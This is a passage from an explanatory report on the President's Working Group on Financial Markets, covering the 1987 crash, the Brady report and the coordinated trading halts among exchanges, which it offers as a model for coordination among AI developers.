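# The President's Working Group on Financial Markets as a model for coordinating AI developers

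## What was the Working Group, and why was it set up after the 1987 crash?

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets is a committee of four senior US financial officials. President Ronald Reagan created it on 18 March 1988, five months after the 1987 stock market crash, to work out what government and the markets should do about the weaknesses the crash had exposed. It has become a point of comparison for artificial intelligence because Anthropic, a leading AI developer, urged its rivals on 4 June 2026 to consider a coordinated pause, as R&D World reported, and somebody would have to bring them together. The US government has also been moving towards forming groups of its own. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration was considering a government-industry working group on evaluating AI models before release. In July the White House announced a body for sharing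 information on software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

In 1987 the businesses that had failed to act together were stock and futures exchanges.

### Shares in New York, futures in Chicago

Until 1982, an investor who wanted to reduce their exposure to the stock market had to sell shares, mostly on the New York Stock Exchange. That year the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, voted to let commodity exchanges trade stock index futures. A stock index tracks the combined price of a fixed list of companies, such as the 500 in the Standard & Poor's 500 (S&P 500). An index future is a contract whose value moves with the index, so one trade gains or loses roughly what trades in all 500 shares would. The main contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile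 Exchange. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), the commission Reagan appointed to investigate the crash, a typical day's futures trading there represented shares worth about twice as much as those traded in New York.

Futures also required less money up front than shares. On 19 October 1987, a professional hedger could take a $130,000 position in the index with a margin, or deposit, of $7,500. Buying the shares themselves would have required a deposit of about $35,000.

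The two cities' markets had different regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), created in response to the 1929 crash, oversaw stocks and stock options, and the CFTC oversaw futures. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set minimum margins on shares, while the futures exchanges set their own. Oversight in Congress was also split. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress May Balk at Panel’s Prescriptions* explained that the Senate banking committee and the House energy and commerce committee oversaw the SEC, while the agriculture committees oversaw the CFTC.

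The exchanges did much of the daily regulation. Each was a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. An exchange set its trading rules, monitored whether members could meet their obligations and supervised the settlement of trades. Its federal regulator approved rule changes, audited the exchange's surveillance and could require or forbid particular rules.

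Two trading strategies tied the stock and futures markets together. One was index arbitrage, which means buying the index in the market where it is cheaper and selling it where it is more expensive. When futures in Chicago fell below the value of the underlying shares, arbitrageurs bought futures and sold baskets of shares through DOT, the New York exchange's automated order system. This normally closed the price gap, but it also passed selling pressure from Chicago to New York.

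Portfolio insurance was a way for pension funds and other large investors to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market, with more cash as the market fell, so managers who followed it kept selling as a decline deepened. Most sold index futures because they were quicker and cheaper to sell than shares, and several of the big portfolio insurance vendors had no authority to sell their clients' shares. Under a typical model, managers had to sell more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall. SEC staff estimated that the strategy covered only $200 million of pension money in 1984, but at least $55 billion of investors' assets by October 1987. Their figures are in a chapter that the Treasury official George Gould (1988) appended to his *Testimony of the Honorable George D. Gould*.

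The strategy depended on finding buyers. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told the Senate Banking Committee in February 1988 that one investor can shed risk by selling, but with rare exceptions the system as a whole cannot, because somebody has to own the shares (*Testimony by Alan Greenspan*, 1988).

### How the selling spread

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October with two pieces of news. The government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, which pushed interest rates up. Members of the House also filed a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, and shares in likely takeover targets collapsed. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 95 points on Wednesday, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday.

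The Task Force estimated that portfolio insurers should by then have sold at least $12 billion of shares or their equivalent in futures, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see the backlog, and some sold ahead of it, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

On Monday 19 October, almost $500 million of sell orders were waiting in DOT, the New York exchange's electronic order system, before trading opened. Many specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, could not match the orders and did not open trading during the first hour. The published indices still used Friday's prices for the unopened shares, so futures in Chicago, which had already dropped, appeared to be at a record discount to the shares. Arbitrageurs sold shares because of this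 apparent discount. When the shares opened far lower, the arbitrageurs realized they had sold at worse prices than planned, and from about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Prices in both cities rallied for an hour.

Portfolio insurance selling then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 and 2 pm the Dow fell by almost 9 per cent and the futures by 14.5 per cent. One institution that had permission to sell shares directly did so in 13 batches of nearly $100 million each. At around 2 pm DOT was so far behind that arbitrageurs could no longer rely on it, and many stopped. The futures market in Chicago lost some of its remaining buyers as a result. Futures sank to 20 index points below the shares, and the discount put off buyers in New York, who took it as a forecast of further falls. The Dow dropped almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

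The Dow closed down 508 points on Monday, a fall of 22.6 per cent, compared with 12.8 per cent on the worst day of the 1929 crash. S&P 500 futures fell by 29 per cent. Over four trading days, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value and the Dow fell by 31 per cent, although only 3 per cent of all shares changed hands. A few sellers accounted for much of the selling pressure. Three portfolio insurers sold just under $2 billion of the $21 billion of shares traded in New York on Monday.

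Tuesday was more dangerous because people began to doubt payments as well as prices. A clearing house collects from the losing side of each day's trades and pays the winning side. Chicago's futures and the country's stock options had separate clearing houses, so a firm whose gains in one offset its losses in the other still had to pay its losses at once and wait for its gains. On Monday the two clearing houses took in $3 billion from their members. On Tuesday two large firms waited until after 3 pm for $1.5 billion that the Chicago clearing house owed them, and rumours spread that it had failed. The Task Force reported that banks withdrew some credit lines. But Greenspan testified that refusals and withdrawals were few and the amounts minor, perhaps because the Federal Reserve had declared before the markets opened that it was ready to supply liquidity.

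Meanwhile each exchange was deciding on its own emergency measures. The New York exchange barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own accounts, which made sense for a market trying to stop a flood of sell orders. But in Chicago this removed the arbitrageurs who would have bought the cheap futures, and futures prices plunged. At 12:15 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading, partly because of a rumour that New York was about to close. New York stayed open, and with futures trading suspended the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. It began falling again once Chicago reopened, and turned around only after several large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares. The Dow ended Tuesday up 102 points.

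People disagreed about how much of the fall to blame on futures and computer models. Greenspan broadly accepted the Task Force's analysis, but he called the plunge "an accident waiting to happen" after years of rising prices, and he noted that stock markets abroad fell about as hard whether or not they had developed futures markets. That is a serious objection to treating portfolio insurance as the root cause, but it does not change the fact that on Tuesday, decisions each exchange made for its own market damaged the other's.

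### The Brady report

Reagan had announced the inquiry on 22 October 1987 and given it 60 days. Its five members came from business and finance. The chairman was Nicholas Brady, a former senator who headed the investment bank Dillon, Read. The inquiry's report of 8 January 1988 soon became known as the Brady report. Its main finding was that shares, index futures and stock options, "traditionally seen as separate markets", were in economic terms one market. The same investment banks dominated all three, the same institutions traded in them, and selling in any of them spread to the others. Rules and regulators designed for separate markets had not been able to cope with the crash.

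The Task Force made five proposals:

- one agency to coordinate the few regulatory questions that cut across markets;
- a unified clearing system for shares, index futures and options;
- consistent margin requirements, so that speculators could not take much larger risks through futures than through shares;
- circuit breakers in all the markets together, meaning rules that stop trading for a set time once prices have fallen by a set amount;
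- information systems that would show who was trading what, and when, in every major market.

Under the first proposal, the SEC and the CFTC would keep responsibility for matters that concerned only their own markets. The new authority would cover the subjects of the other four proposals: clearing and credit, margins, circuit breakers and market information. Newspapers overstated the proposal when they described it as a single agency to oversee the financial markets.

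The Task Force then considered the candidates. It saw some merit in self-regulatory organisations, since an exchange is closest to its own market and has its own reasons to keep that market sound. But no exchange had authority over the others, and none had an apparent incentive to protect the financial system as a whole. The SEC and the CFTC, separately or together, knew their own markets better than the connections between them. The Treasury had the breadth but served at the pleasure of the president. A new body would cost more and have less expertise. The Federal Reserve was the strongest candidate because it had to rescue the system in a crisis anyway, but the Task Force's members said they had lacked the time and the mandate to make a definitive recommendation.

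The Brady Report also considered a joint committee of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, but advised against it. It warned that each representative might keep defending the interests of his own market, that responsibility "could become diffuse", and that a committee might be too cumbersome when immediate action was needed. Ten weeks later, Reagan set up a committee of those three agencies and the Treasury, with the Treasury as chair.

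The exchanges faced a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all held back, but each would lose by holding back alone. The institutions selling on 19 October faced one too. Slower selling by everybody would have softened the fall, but a fund that waited by itself would have sold later at a worse price. For the exchanges, the difficulty was slowing trading in a panic. In *Statement by Alan Greenspan*, Greenspan (1988) told the Senate on 31 March that a limit on price falls in the futures market would tend to push traders into the stock market unless similar restraints applied there. He trusted the exchanges to fix most of their own weaknesses, because they had the knowledge and the motive, but he made an exception for problems where acting alone could do harm and the exchanges had no way to act jointly.

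### Why the White House chose a committee

The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988) reported that Reagan called the Brady report a significant contribution but "stopped far short of endorsing" its recommendations. He wanted to see the studies still to come from the SEC and the CFTC, and those by the New York and Chicago exchanges. These bodies disagreed. The New York exchange wanted to move index futures onto the stock exchanges, where the SEC would supervise them. David Ruder, the SEC's chairman, wanted the government to set margins on index futures. The economist Merton Miller, who chaired the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry, thought that futures exchanges already set margins sensibly, and he saw no reason for one agency to regulate both markets, "certainly not the Federal Reserve".

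The Federal Reserve was the leading candidate to oversee securities markets, but it did not want the job. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Greenspan warned that giving it this role might lead people to presume that the federal safety net for banks now covered those markets too. Investors who expected a rescue would take larger risks. The Task Force, which preferred the Federal Reserve for the role, had listed the same danger as one drawback of that choice. The Federal Reserve had also spent part of the 1980s trying to give away its only power over the stock market, which was setting margins.

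Congress was no more willing. Moving powers between the SEC and the CFTC would also have moved oversight of them between congressional committees, and the agriculture committees were sensitive to the future industry's wishes. William Proxmire, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, predicted a week after the report that Congress would "leave as much as possible to the status quo". A member of his committee's staff thought a single jurisdiction for all stock-related instruments was probably right in a world without politics, but did not expect it to happen.

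A presidential committee needed no legislation and took no power away from anybody. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility* described it as a way for the administration to settle its own disputes over the Brady proposals. In the White House statement of 18 March 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988), the president's staff argued that regulators and market participants could do much "within the existing legal framework". They attached a list of 29 issues for the group to consider. The Brady report's chief recommendation appeared only as part of one item near the end of the list, on whether the markets needed more formal coordination, different regulatory regimes, emergency powers or a "tie-breaking referee".

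Gould, who chaired the group's working sessions for the Treasury, rejected the charge from critics in Congress that it was a "stalling device." He argued that the group could take practical steps at once, while legislation would face a long debate. Greenspan also suggested that a law requiring a new structure was premature. A bill then before the Senate, the Intermarket Coordination Act, would have put the chairmen of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC on a statutory committee. He wondered what would happen when commissioners who disagreed with their own chairman had to carry out the committee's decisions, and he suggested that the Working Group would test whether such an arrangement was feasible.

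### Executive Order 12631

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The National Archives' *Executive Order 12631* (1988) is about a page long and has three sections.

Under Section 1, the group consists of the Secretary of the Treasury, who chairs it, and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC. Each member may send a designee. Treasury Secretary James Baker oversaw the group in 1988, but Gould served as its working chairman.

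| Member | Who sat in 1988 | Authority over the markets |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | George Gould, for James Baker | No supervisory power over stock or futures exchanges |
| Federal Reserve | Alan Greenspan | Margins on stocks and stock options; bank lending to securities firms; supply of liquidity in a crisis |
| SEC | David Ruder | Supervision of stock and options exchanges, including approval of their rule changes |
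| CFTC | Wendy Gramm | Supervision of futures exchanges, but power over margins only in emergencies |

Under Section 2(a) of the order, the group was to "identify and consider" the major issues raised by the studies of the crash, along with any recommendations that might improve the integrity, efficiency, orderliness and competitiveness of the markets and maintain investor confidence. It was also to consider how to carry out those recommendations, including what agencies could do with the legal powers they already had, for example by coordinating their policies and planning for emergencies. The clause does not give the group power to make decisions or direct others.

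Section 2(b) requires the group to consult exchanges, clearing houses, self-regulatory bodies and major market participants "as appropriate", which lets the members decide whom to consult and when. The aim is to find "private sector solutions wherever possible", so the members are to look first for changes that the exchanges and firms would make themselves. The White House statement added Congress to those whom the president wanted the group to consult.

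Section 2(c) required the group to report to the president within 60 days and "periodically thereafter", with views on new legislation if appropriate. The first report came in May 1988. The order set no final report or closing date, so the group could continue indefinitely after beginning with the studies of the 1987 crash. Its members recommended in May that it do so.

Under Section 3, federal agencies must give the group the information it needs, as far as the law permits. Members receive no extra pay, and the Treasury provides administrative support if funds are available.

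### What the group lacked, and what its members had

No statute established the Working Group, and it could not make rules, fine firms, close markets or demand documents from exchanges. It had no budget or staff of its own and relied on people from the member agencies. The order creating it contains no voting procedure, and the chairman could not overrule the other members, three of whom led independent agencies. *Financial Regulatory Coordination* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described the group as an informal coordination mechanism and found that the officials involved were generally averse to making it more formal.

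The group's members had much more power than the group itself. An exchange discussing private solutions with the group was talking to the agency that supervised it and approved its rules, with the central bank that had just supplied the markets with liquidity also present. The exchange also knew that Congress was preparing bills. Gould told the House Agriculture Committee in June 1988 that the group's mere existence had helped "keep the pressure" on exchanges and market participants to devise their own reforms. He had an interest in presenting the group as effective, and exchanges had begun raising margins and expanding their systems before it met. But his account fits the exchanges' incentives, since one that refused to cooperate had reason to fear being compelled by a rule or a law.

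In their May 1988 report, the members agreed unanimously on coordinated trading halts, a programme of work on clearing and credit, and planning for future emergencies. They did not endorse the single agency proposed in the Brady report and suggested continuing their own group instead. On margins, they agreed only that existing levels were adequate to protect the financial system. Ruder wanted higher margins on futures to restrain speculation, but the other three did not support him. The group had no way to resolve the disagreement and could only record each member's position.

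The group's members also had the least authority over margins, because the law left futures margins to the exchanges except in an emergency. The group therefore had less bargaining power on margins than on any other subject. The Los Angeles Times judged that the recommendations as a whole appeared to be the most that the various markets would accept voluntarily. Brady was more positive, and thought the group had "got about 80% of what is needed", with margin regulation the missing piece.

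### Two common errors

Executive Order 12631 created the Working Group on 18 March 1988, though writers sometimes date it to 1987. The Brady inquiry was a separate, temporary body that Reagan announced in October 1987, the month of the crash, and formally established by executive order on 5 November. One of the Working Group's tasks was to decide what to do with the inquiry's recommendations.

No financial firm sat on the Working Group, though people also get this wrong. They may again be confusing it with the earlier inquiry, in which private finance was heavily involved. Besides Brady, the Task Force's members included Robert Kirby, who chaired the investment manager Capital Guardian Trust. Among the firms it thanked for lending staff and other help free of charge were four competitors, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers. Those people were investigating a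 crash, not negotiating the terms on which their employers would do business. The Working Group that followed had only officials as members, and under the order its four members would consult exchanges or banks only if they thought it appropriate.

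## How did competing exchanges come to adopt the same trading halts?

In October 1988, a year after the crash, American stock, options and futures exchanges began to adopt a common rule for halting trading when the market fell sharply. If the Dow fell 250 points in a day, they would all stop trading for an hour. If the loss then reached 400 points, they would stop for two more hours. The Working Group had proposed those figures in May, and the halts are its clearest success in getting competitors to act together.

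### The cost of stopping alone

An exchange earns fees on trades, so closing for an hour costs it money. Closing while its rivals stay open costs it more, because customers can trade the same shares on another exchange, or sell index futures in Chicago when they cannot sell shares in New York.

When one exchange halts trading in a panic, a rival that stays open gains orders it may not want. Most of these orders are to sell, and the rival's dealers must find buyers or let prices drop. Gould made a related argument when critics wanted to curb index arbitrage, saying that cutting the link between the Chicago and New York markets could send more selling directly into the stock market.

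When one exchange tried even a modest restraint alone, firms got around it. In January 1988 the New York Stock Exchange asked its member firms not to use its automated order systems for index arbitrage on days when the Dow moved 75 points. In February it lowered the threshold to 50. Staff at the SEC (1988) studied two such days in April and found the restriction largely ineffective, because firms sent the same orders to the trading floor manually.

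Each exchange's best choice therefore depended on what the others did. An exchange that halted alone lost trade, but one that stayed open alone in a real panic could be swamped with selling, so it made sense to halt if the others were certain to. Many collective-action problems are harder, because each member does best by carrying on while everyone else holds back. The exchanges mostly needed to agree on when to halt and to have some confidence that the others would do the same.

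### The interim report of May 1988

In its interim report to Reagan, released on 16 May 1988, the Working Group recommended that trading halt at the same points in every American market for shares, options on individual shares, index options and index futures. A later report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) put the two triggers at falls equal to about 12 and 20 per cent of the Dow's level in May 1988. The group's members expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near those percentages.

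They worked from two principles, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998): halts should be rare, and all equity-related markets should halt together. Gould said the aim was to replace unplanned closures with planned ones, without making closures more frequent. A planned halt would give traders time to find out what was happening and decide whether to buy or sell. John Bachmann, who chaired the Securities Industry Association, thought this would bring in buyers. In the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Will Allow Trading Halts if Prices Plunge*, he recalled that many small investors had wanted to buy at the low prices of October 1987 but lacked the information they needed.

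The Dow had fallen by more than 250 points on only one day in its history, 19 October 1987. Robert Kirby, who had served on the Brady inquiry, thought the 250-point trigger was far too high. He told the Los Angeles Times that he would rather see a 15-minute halt after a 100-point fall, so that halts became routine. But the high trigger probably made the proposal easier to accept, because an exchange that agreed to it could expect to lose an hour's business only rarely.

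### From proposal to rule

In July the New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange proposed a joint package based on the Working Group's two halts. It also included "shock absorbers" for smaller falls. When S&P 500 futures dropped 12 points, roughly equal to 96 points on the Dow, Chicago would not let their price fall further for half an hour. New York would put computerised orders for whole baskets of shares into a separate file for five minutes, match buyers with sellers, and tell the specialists about any imbalance. The SEC approved New York's half on condition that Chicago's half also won approval, so that New York would not be restraining its traders alone.

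Each exchange then had to change its own rules and file the change with its own regulator. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (1996) lists the letters in which the futures exchanges notified the CFTC:

- the Chicago Board of Trade on 29 July 1988;
- the Kansas City Board of Trade on 10 August;
- the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on 1 September;
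- the New York Futures Exchange on 2 September.

The New York Stock Exchange filed with the SEC in September for a one-year trial of trading halts. The Chicago Board Options Exchange wrote its rule so that its halts would follow New York's.

On 18 October the SEC approved the filings of these two exchanges, the American Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), effective 20 October. Its staff asked the remaining stock and options exchanges to take up the matter at their October board meetings. The SEC approved a rule for the Chicago stock exchange later that month, for the Boston, Pacific and Philadelphia exchanges in December, and for the Cincinnati exchange in January 1989. The arrangement therefore began without some of the smaller exchanges, which had no matching rule for up to three months.

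### Who could have refused

Either of the two leading exchanges could have blocked the plan. If New York or Chicago had refused, the other would have been back to halting trading alone. No single regulator could have saved the plan, because each supervised only one of the two exchanges.

The Working Group's contribution was to commit both regulators publicly to the same numbers. Even Ruder, who had lost the argument on margins, called the agreement on the halts "an important protection against market panic" in *Statement to the President by Chairman Ruder* (Ruder, 1988). An exchange that held out would have faced both the threat of legislation and a regulator already committed to the plan.

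The NASD came closest to refusing. It supervised the over-the-counter market, where dealers traded shares through the NASDAQ quotation network instead of on an exchange floor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* (1988), its board voted "overwhelmingly" against supporting circuit breakers in March and again in May. In July, its president, Joseph Hardiman, saw no sign that the directors had changed their minds.

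The SEC then asked the NASD for its views on the Working Group's proposal, and the board replied on 20 September with a policy statement (reprinted in SEC 1995). The directors still opposed, in principle, closing markets based on "arbitrary formulae". They wanted each market to judge an emergency for itself after talking to the others and to federal regulators. But they acknowledged that the risks to a single market that stayed open while all the others had halted "could be unacceptable", so they promised to halt trading whenever the other major markets did and the SEC requested it. The SEC asked the NASD to act as quickly as practicable once New York and the other stock markets had stopped.

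The NASD thus joined without accepting the reasoning behind the halts or adopting the 250- and 400-point formula. It said it feared being the last market open, though a request from its supervisor must also have influenced the decision. AI developers have no obvious reason for a similar fear, since one that kept working while its rivals paused would gain an advantage.

Elsewhere, a shared wish to coordinate has often not led to coordination. In *Circuit Breakers*, a worldwide survey of trading venues, 20 of the 29 exchanges that responded favoured coordinating halts with other venues, but only 32 per cent of those that used circuit breakers already did so.

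### What came of the other recommendations

The interim report also dealt with margins, clearing and credit, contingency planning and the capacity of trading systems. The members recommended no increase in margins. By then futures traders had to put up about 13 per cent of a contract's value, compared with at least 10 per cent before the crash, while buyers of shares had to put up at least 50 per cent. Critics found this gap alarming. The members concluded that even a consistent regime would set significantly higher margins for shares, because a single share is more volatile than an index of 500 and buyers of shares had longer to settle their margins. They added that deposits large enough to cover every possible price move would do unacceptable damage to trading. In 1995 the NASD's board was still asking Congress to give the SEC authority over margins.

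The members took more action on clearing, for which they set out an agenda of measures. *CFTC Status Report on Working Group Recommendations Regarding Clearing and Settlement* (Gramm, 1988), which the CFTC's chairman sent to Ruder on 1 December 1988, describes the steps that the agency and the bodies it supervised had taken. By 1998 share trades settled in three days, and payments reached the clearing system in same-day funds. Major clearing agencies for shares and futures had also made cross-margining agreements, under which a firm's gains in one market can count against its losses in the other. This addressed the cash squeeze of October 1987, but the agreements did not create the single clearing system that the Brady inquiry had wanted.

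Contingency planning consisted largely of making sure people could reach each other. The SEC's staff wrote a plan that assigned teams to watch particular markets in a crisis and listed whom to call at each exchange and agency. The exchanges set up a coordinating body, the Conference on Intermarket Communication, which compiled a contact directory and arranged a conference line to connect all the trading floors.

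On capacity, the members mainly encouraged work that the exchanges had already begun. The New York exchange's systems could handle an estimated 400 million shares a day at the time of the crash, when 608 million changed hands. By October 1988 the exchange had improved its systems enough to process 600 million a day without significant delays.

### How the thresholds went stale

The triggers were set in points, so the percentage fall needed to stop trading depended on the Dow's close the previous day. In October 1988, with the Dow at about 2,140, the triggers of 250 and 400 points equalled falls of 11.7 and 18.7 per cent. When the Dow closed at 6,094 on 18 October 1996, the same triggers equalled falls of only 4.1 and 6.6 per cent.

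The SEC doubted that a fall of 4.1 per cent justified closing every market in the country. A one-day fall of 12 per cent had occurred only once since 1945, while falls of 4.1 per cent had occurred 13 times. The Working Group had anticipated quarterly reviews, but these had led to no change in the triggers in eight years. The group could not amend an exchange's rules, and an exchange that changed its trigger alone would have broken the coordination that made the halts useful. Revising the triggers required the same agreement among rivals as the original rule, but without the urgency of a recent crash.

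The SEC had some leverage because several exchanges, including New York, still ran their halts as temporary trials that it had to renew. In October 1996 it extended three of these trials for six months instead of the usual year, and told the exchanges to submit new triggers by 3 February 1997. The exchanges proposed triggers of 350 and 550 points. The SEC and the CFTC approved these in January 1997, although the SEC still thought them too low.

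| Date | Lower trigger | Higher trigger |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (11.7%) | 400 points (18.7%) |
| October 1996 | 250 points (4.1%) | 400 points (6.6%) |
| New triggers, as the exchanges filed them | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) |

The markets first halted under these rules on 27 October 1997. The Dow had closed the previous session at 7,715. At 2:36 pm it was down 350 points, and trading stopped for half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the loss had reached 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt and ended the session 30 minutes early. If the triggers had matched the percentages of 1988, they would have been about 900 and 1,440 points, and the market would have stayed open all day.

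Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that neither halt had been necessary. Dealers had enough capital, the trading systems were handling the volume, and nobody reported widespread panic selling. Most traders waited during the first halt. The next day the Dow fell further in the morning, then recovered to close 337 points higher.

Other rules set in points had also become tighter as the market rose. New York reintroduced its restriction on index arbitrage in a new form in 1990, and it applied whenever the Dow moved 50 points. That was 1.7 per cent in July 1990 but only about 0.6 per cent by early 1998, when the restriction was taking effect more than once a day on average. The paired shock absorbers also stopped matching. Chicago raised its 12-point limit to 15 points and later to 25, but New York kept its own at 12 and diverted computerised orders 37 times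 in 1997.

In November 1997 the SEC brought together the exchanges and the CFTC's staff. They agreed that the triggers should rise, but not on the details. By April 1998 they had settled on percentages, and the two regulators approved halts after falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow. The New York exchange would convert these into points at the start of each quarter. The markets' rules still differed, because Chicago's futures could not fall by more than 20 per cent in a day, whereas before 2 pm the stock exchanges would allow trading between the 20 and 30 per cent levels.

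These triggers were too high to stop trading during a sudden crash. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell by about 9 per cent and rebounded within minutes. Trading did not stop, and because the fall came after 2:30 pm, even a 10 per cent loss would not have stopped it. The SEC (2012) approved revised rules in May 2012, which took effect in April 2013. They replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500 and recalculated the triggers every day. Before 3:25 pm, a fall of 7 per cent now stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day.

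### Whether the halts help

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the selling they are meant to interrupt. An investor who might have waited until tomorrow sells today for fear of being locked in. That pushes the price closer to the trigger, which gives other investors more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In "The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers", summarised by MIT Sloan, the economist Hui Chen and his co-authors compared a model market with a circuit breaker to an otherwise identical one without. The breaker generally lowered prices, and the prospect of a halt made some investors sell aggressively.

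The case for halts also rests on investors' fear that others will sell. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare a collapse in share prices to a bank run, in which people rush to get out because they expect others to. A halt can interrupt such a run, but the paper describes circuit breakers as poorly understood and says it is often unclear how best to set them. Since theory allows for both effects, the question is which has prevailed in practice.

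The two halts of October 1997 give mixed evidence on whether prices are drawn towards a trigger as they near it. Before the first halt, the Dow came within seven points of the trigger at 1:59 pm and then rose by about 70, which counts against such an effect. After trading resumed, shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.10 per cent a minute, more than three times as fast as in the hour and a half before the first halt, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Staff of the Working Group thought that fear of an early close might have sped up the selling. But prices did not accelerate steadily towards the second trigger, and the staff drew no firm conclusion from one afternoon.

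China's experience is the strongest evidence for a magnet effect. On 1 January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after the main index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The breaker closed the market on 4 January and again on 7 January, this time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the breaker that evening. Later in 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling had intensified as prices neared the 7 per cent level, and recommended raising the American trigger from 7 to 10 per cent.

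The Chinese rule was much like the American one of October 1997. In both, the second trigger was less than three percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it ended the day's trading. Investors coming out of the first pause had good reason to sell before that happened. Under the American rules since 2013, the first two triggers are six points apart and lead only to short pauses, and trading ends for the day if the market falls 20 per cent.

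The United States did not use its revised halts until March 2020, when the spread of Covid-19 set off four in ten days.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator at the SEC's request, with advice from large trading firms. The study concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. After trading resumed, volatility fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

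They found no sign of a magnet effect either, and advised keeping the trigger at 7 per cent. They pointed out that on 11 March the index fell by 6.1 per cent without going on to reach 7, and that on the four halt days it kept falling after the pause, so prices were not settling at 7 per cent. The second observation is weak evidence, because a magnet effect would appear in the selling before a halt. On three of the four days, there were less than six minutes of regular trading before the halt to examine.

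The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) used detailed trading data from that period and found that traders tended to hold back from trading aggressively just before the halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. Both studies came from organisations with an interest in the rules they were judging, and neither could show what would have happened on those days without a halt. Still, together with the Chinese case, they suggest that a short pause does little harm, while the threat of an early close can make a fall worse.

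March 2020 also tested coordination between exchanges. On each of the four days, the New York exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent, and kept it open until every share was trading again. Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time. But the Chicago Mercantile Exchange did not receive the stock market's automatic halt message. Its staff waited to hear the announcement on the call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during the four delays.

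The limits on futures did not match those on shares either. Overnight, Chicago's futures could fall by only 5 per cent, and they had reached that limit before three of the four halts. In October 2020 the Chicago exchange raised the limit to 7 per cent and arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares, so that traders in New York would have a price to refer to.

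## What did the Working Group do in later decades, and where did it fall short?

After its report of May 1988, the Working Group gradually stopped meeting. In 1991 it did some follow-up work on the crash, but *Background on the President’s Working Group on Financial Markets* (2007) describes it as relatively inactive until 1994, when Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen revived it. The executive order set no schedule of meetings, so the group's activity depended on the Treasury secretary's interest.

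Congress tried to keep the members at work through the Market Reform Act of 1990, which required them to report every year until 1995 on how they were coordinating regulation, preparing for emergencies and judging margin levels. In October 1994 the group's chairman sent a House committee a list of about 80 steps that seven federal regulators and other bodies had taken or proposed to reduce financial risk. John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled in his *April 8, 1997 Letter to Treasury Secretary Robert E. Rubin* (1997) that Congress had decided against broad new powers for regulators "on the strength of these representations". He wrote after the Dow had fallen nearly 8 per cent in less than four weeks, and he asked what had become of each step. The annual reports had ended by then, so nobody had a continuing duty to account for the list Congress had relied on when it decided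 not to legislate.

The GAO reviewed the revived group in January 2000. Senior staff from the four agencies met about every two weeks to compare views on markets, legislation and each agency's work. The members themselves met mostly in response to market events. The group, its agencies or the exchanges had dealt with all 29 issues on the White House's 1988 list. The group had done most of its newer work after market events, either on its members' initiative or because Congress asked.

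The officials valued this informality, but several members of Congress doubted that the group could coordinate effectively. There had been proposals since 1994 to establish it by statute, but Congress did not pass one. The GAO thought a statute could give the group more continuity, which it had lacked in the early 1990s, but would raise questions about its resources and structure.

### The dispute over derivatives

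The group's most damaging episode began with a question from one of its own members about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate. Futures are derivatives that trade on exchanges, where a clearing house guarantees each contract. Banks and companies also arrange derivatives privately, or "over the counter". The most common of these is a swap, in which two parties exchange streams of payments. A company with a variable-rate loan can use one to fix its interest costs. No clearing house guarantees a private swap, so each side bears the risk that the other will default.

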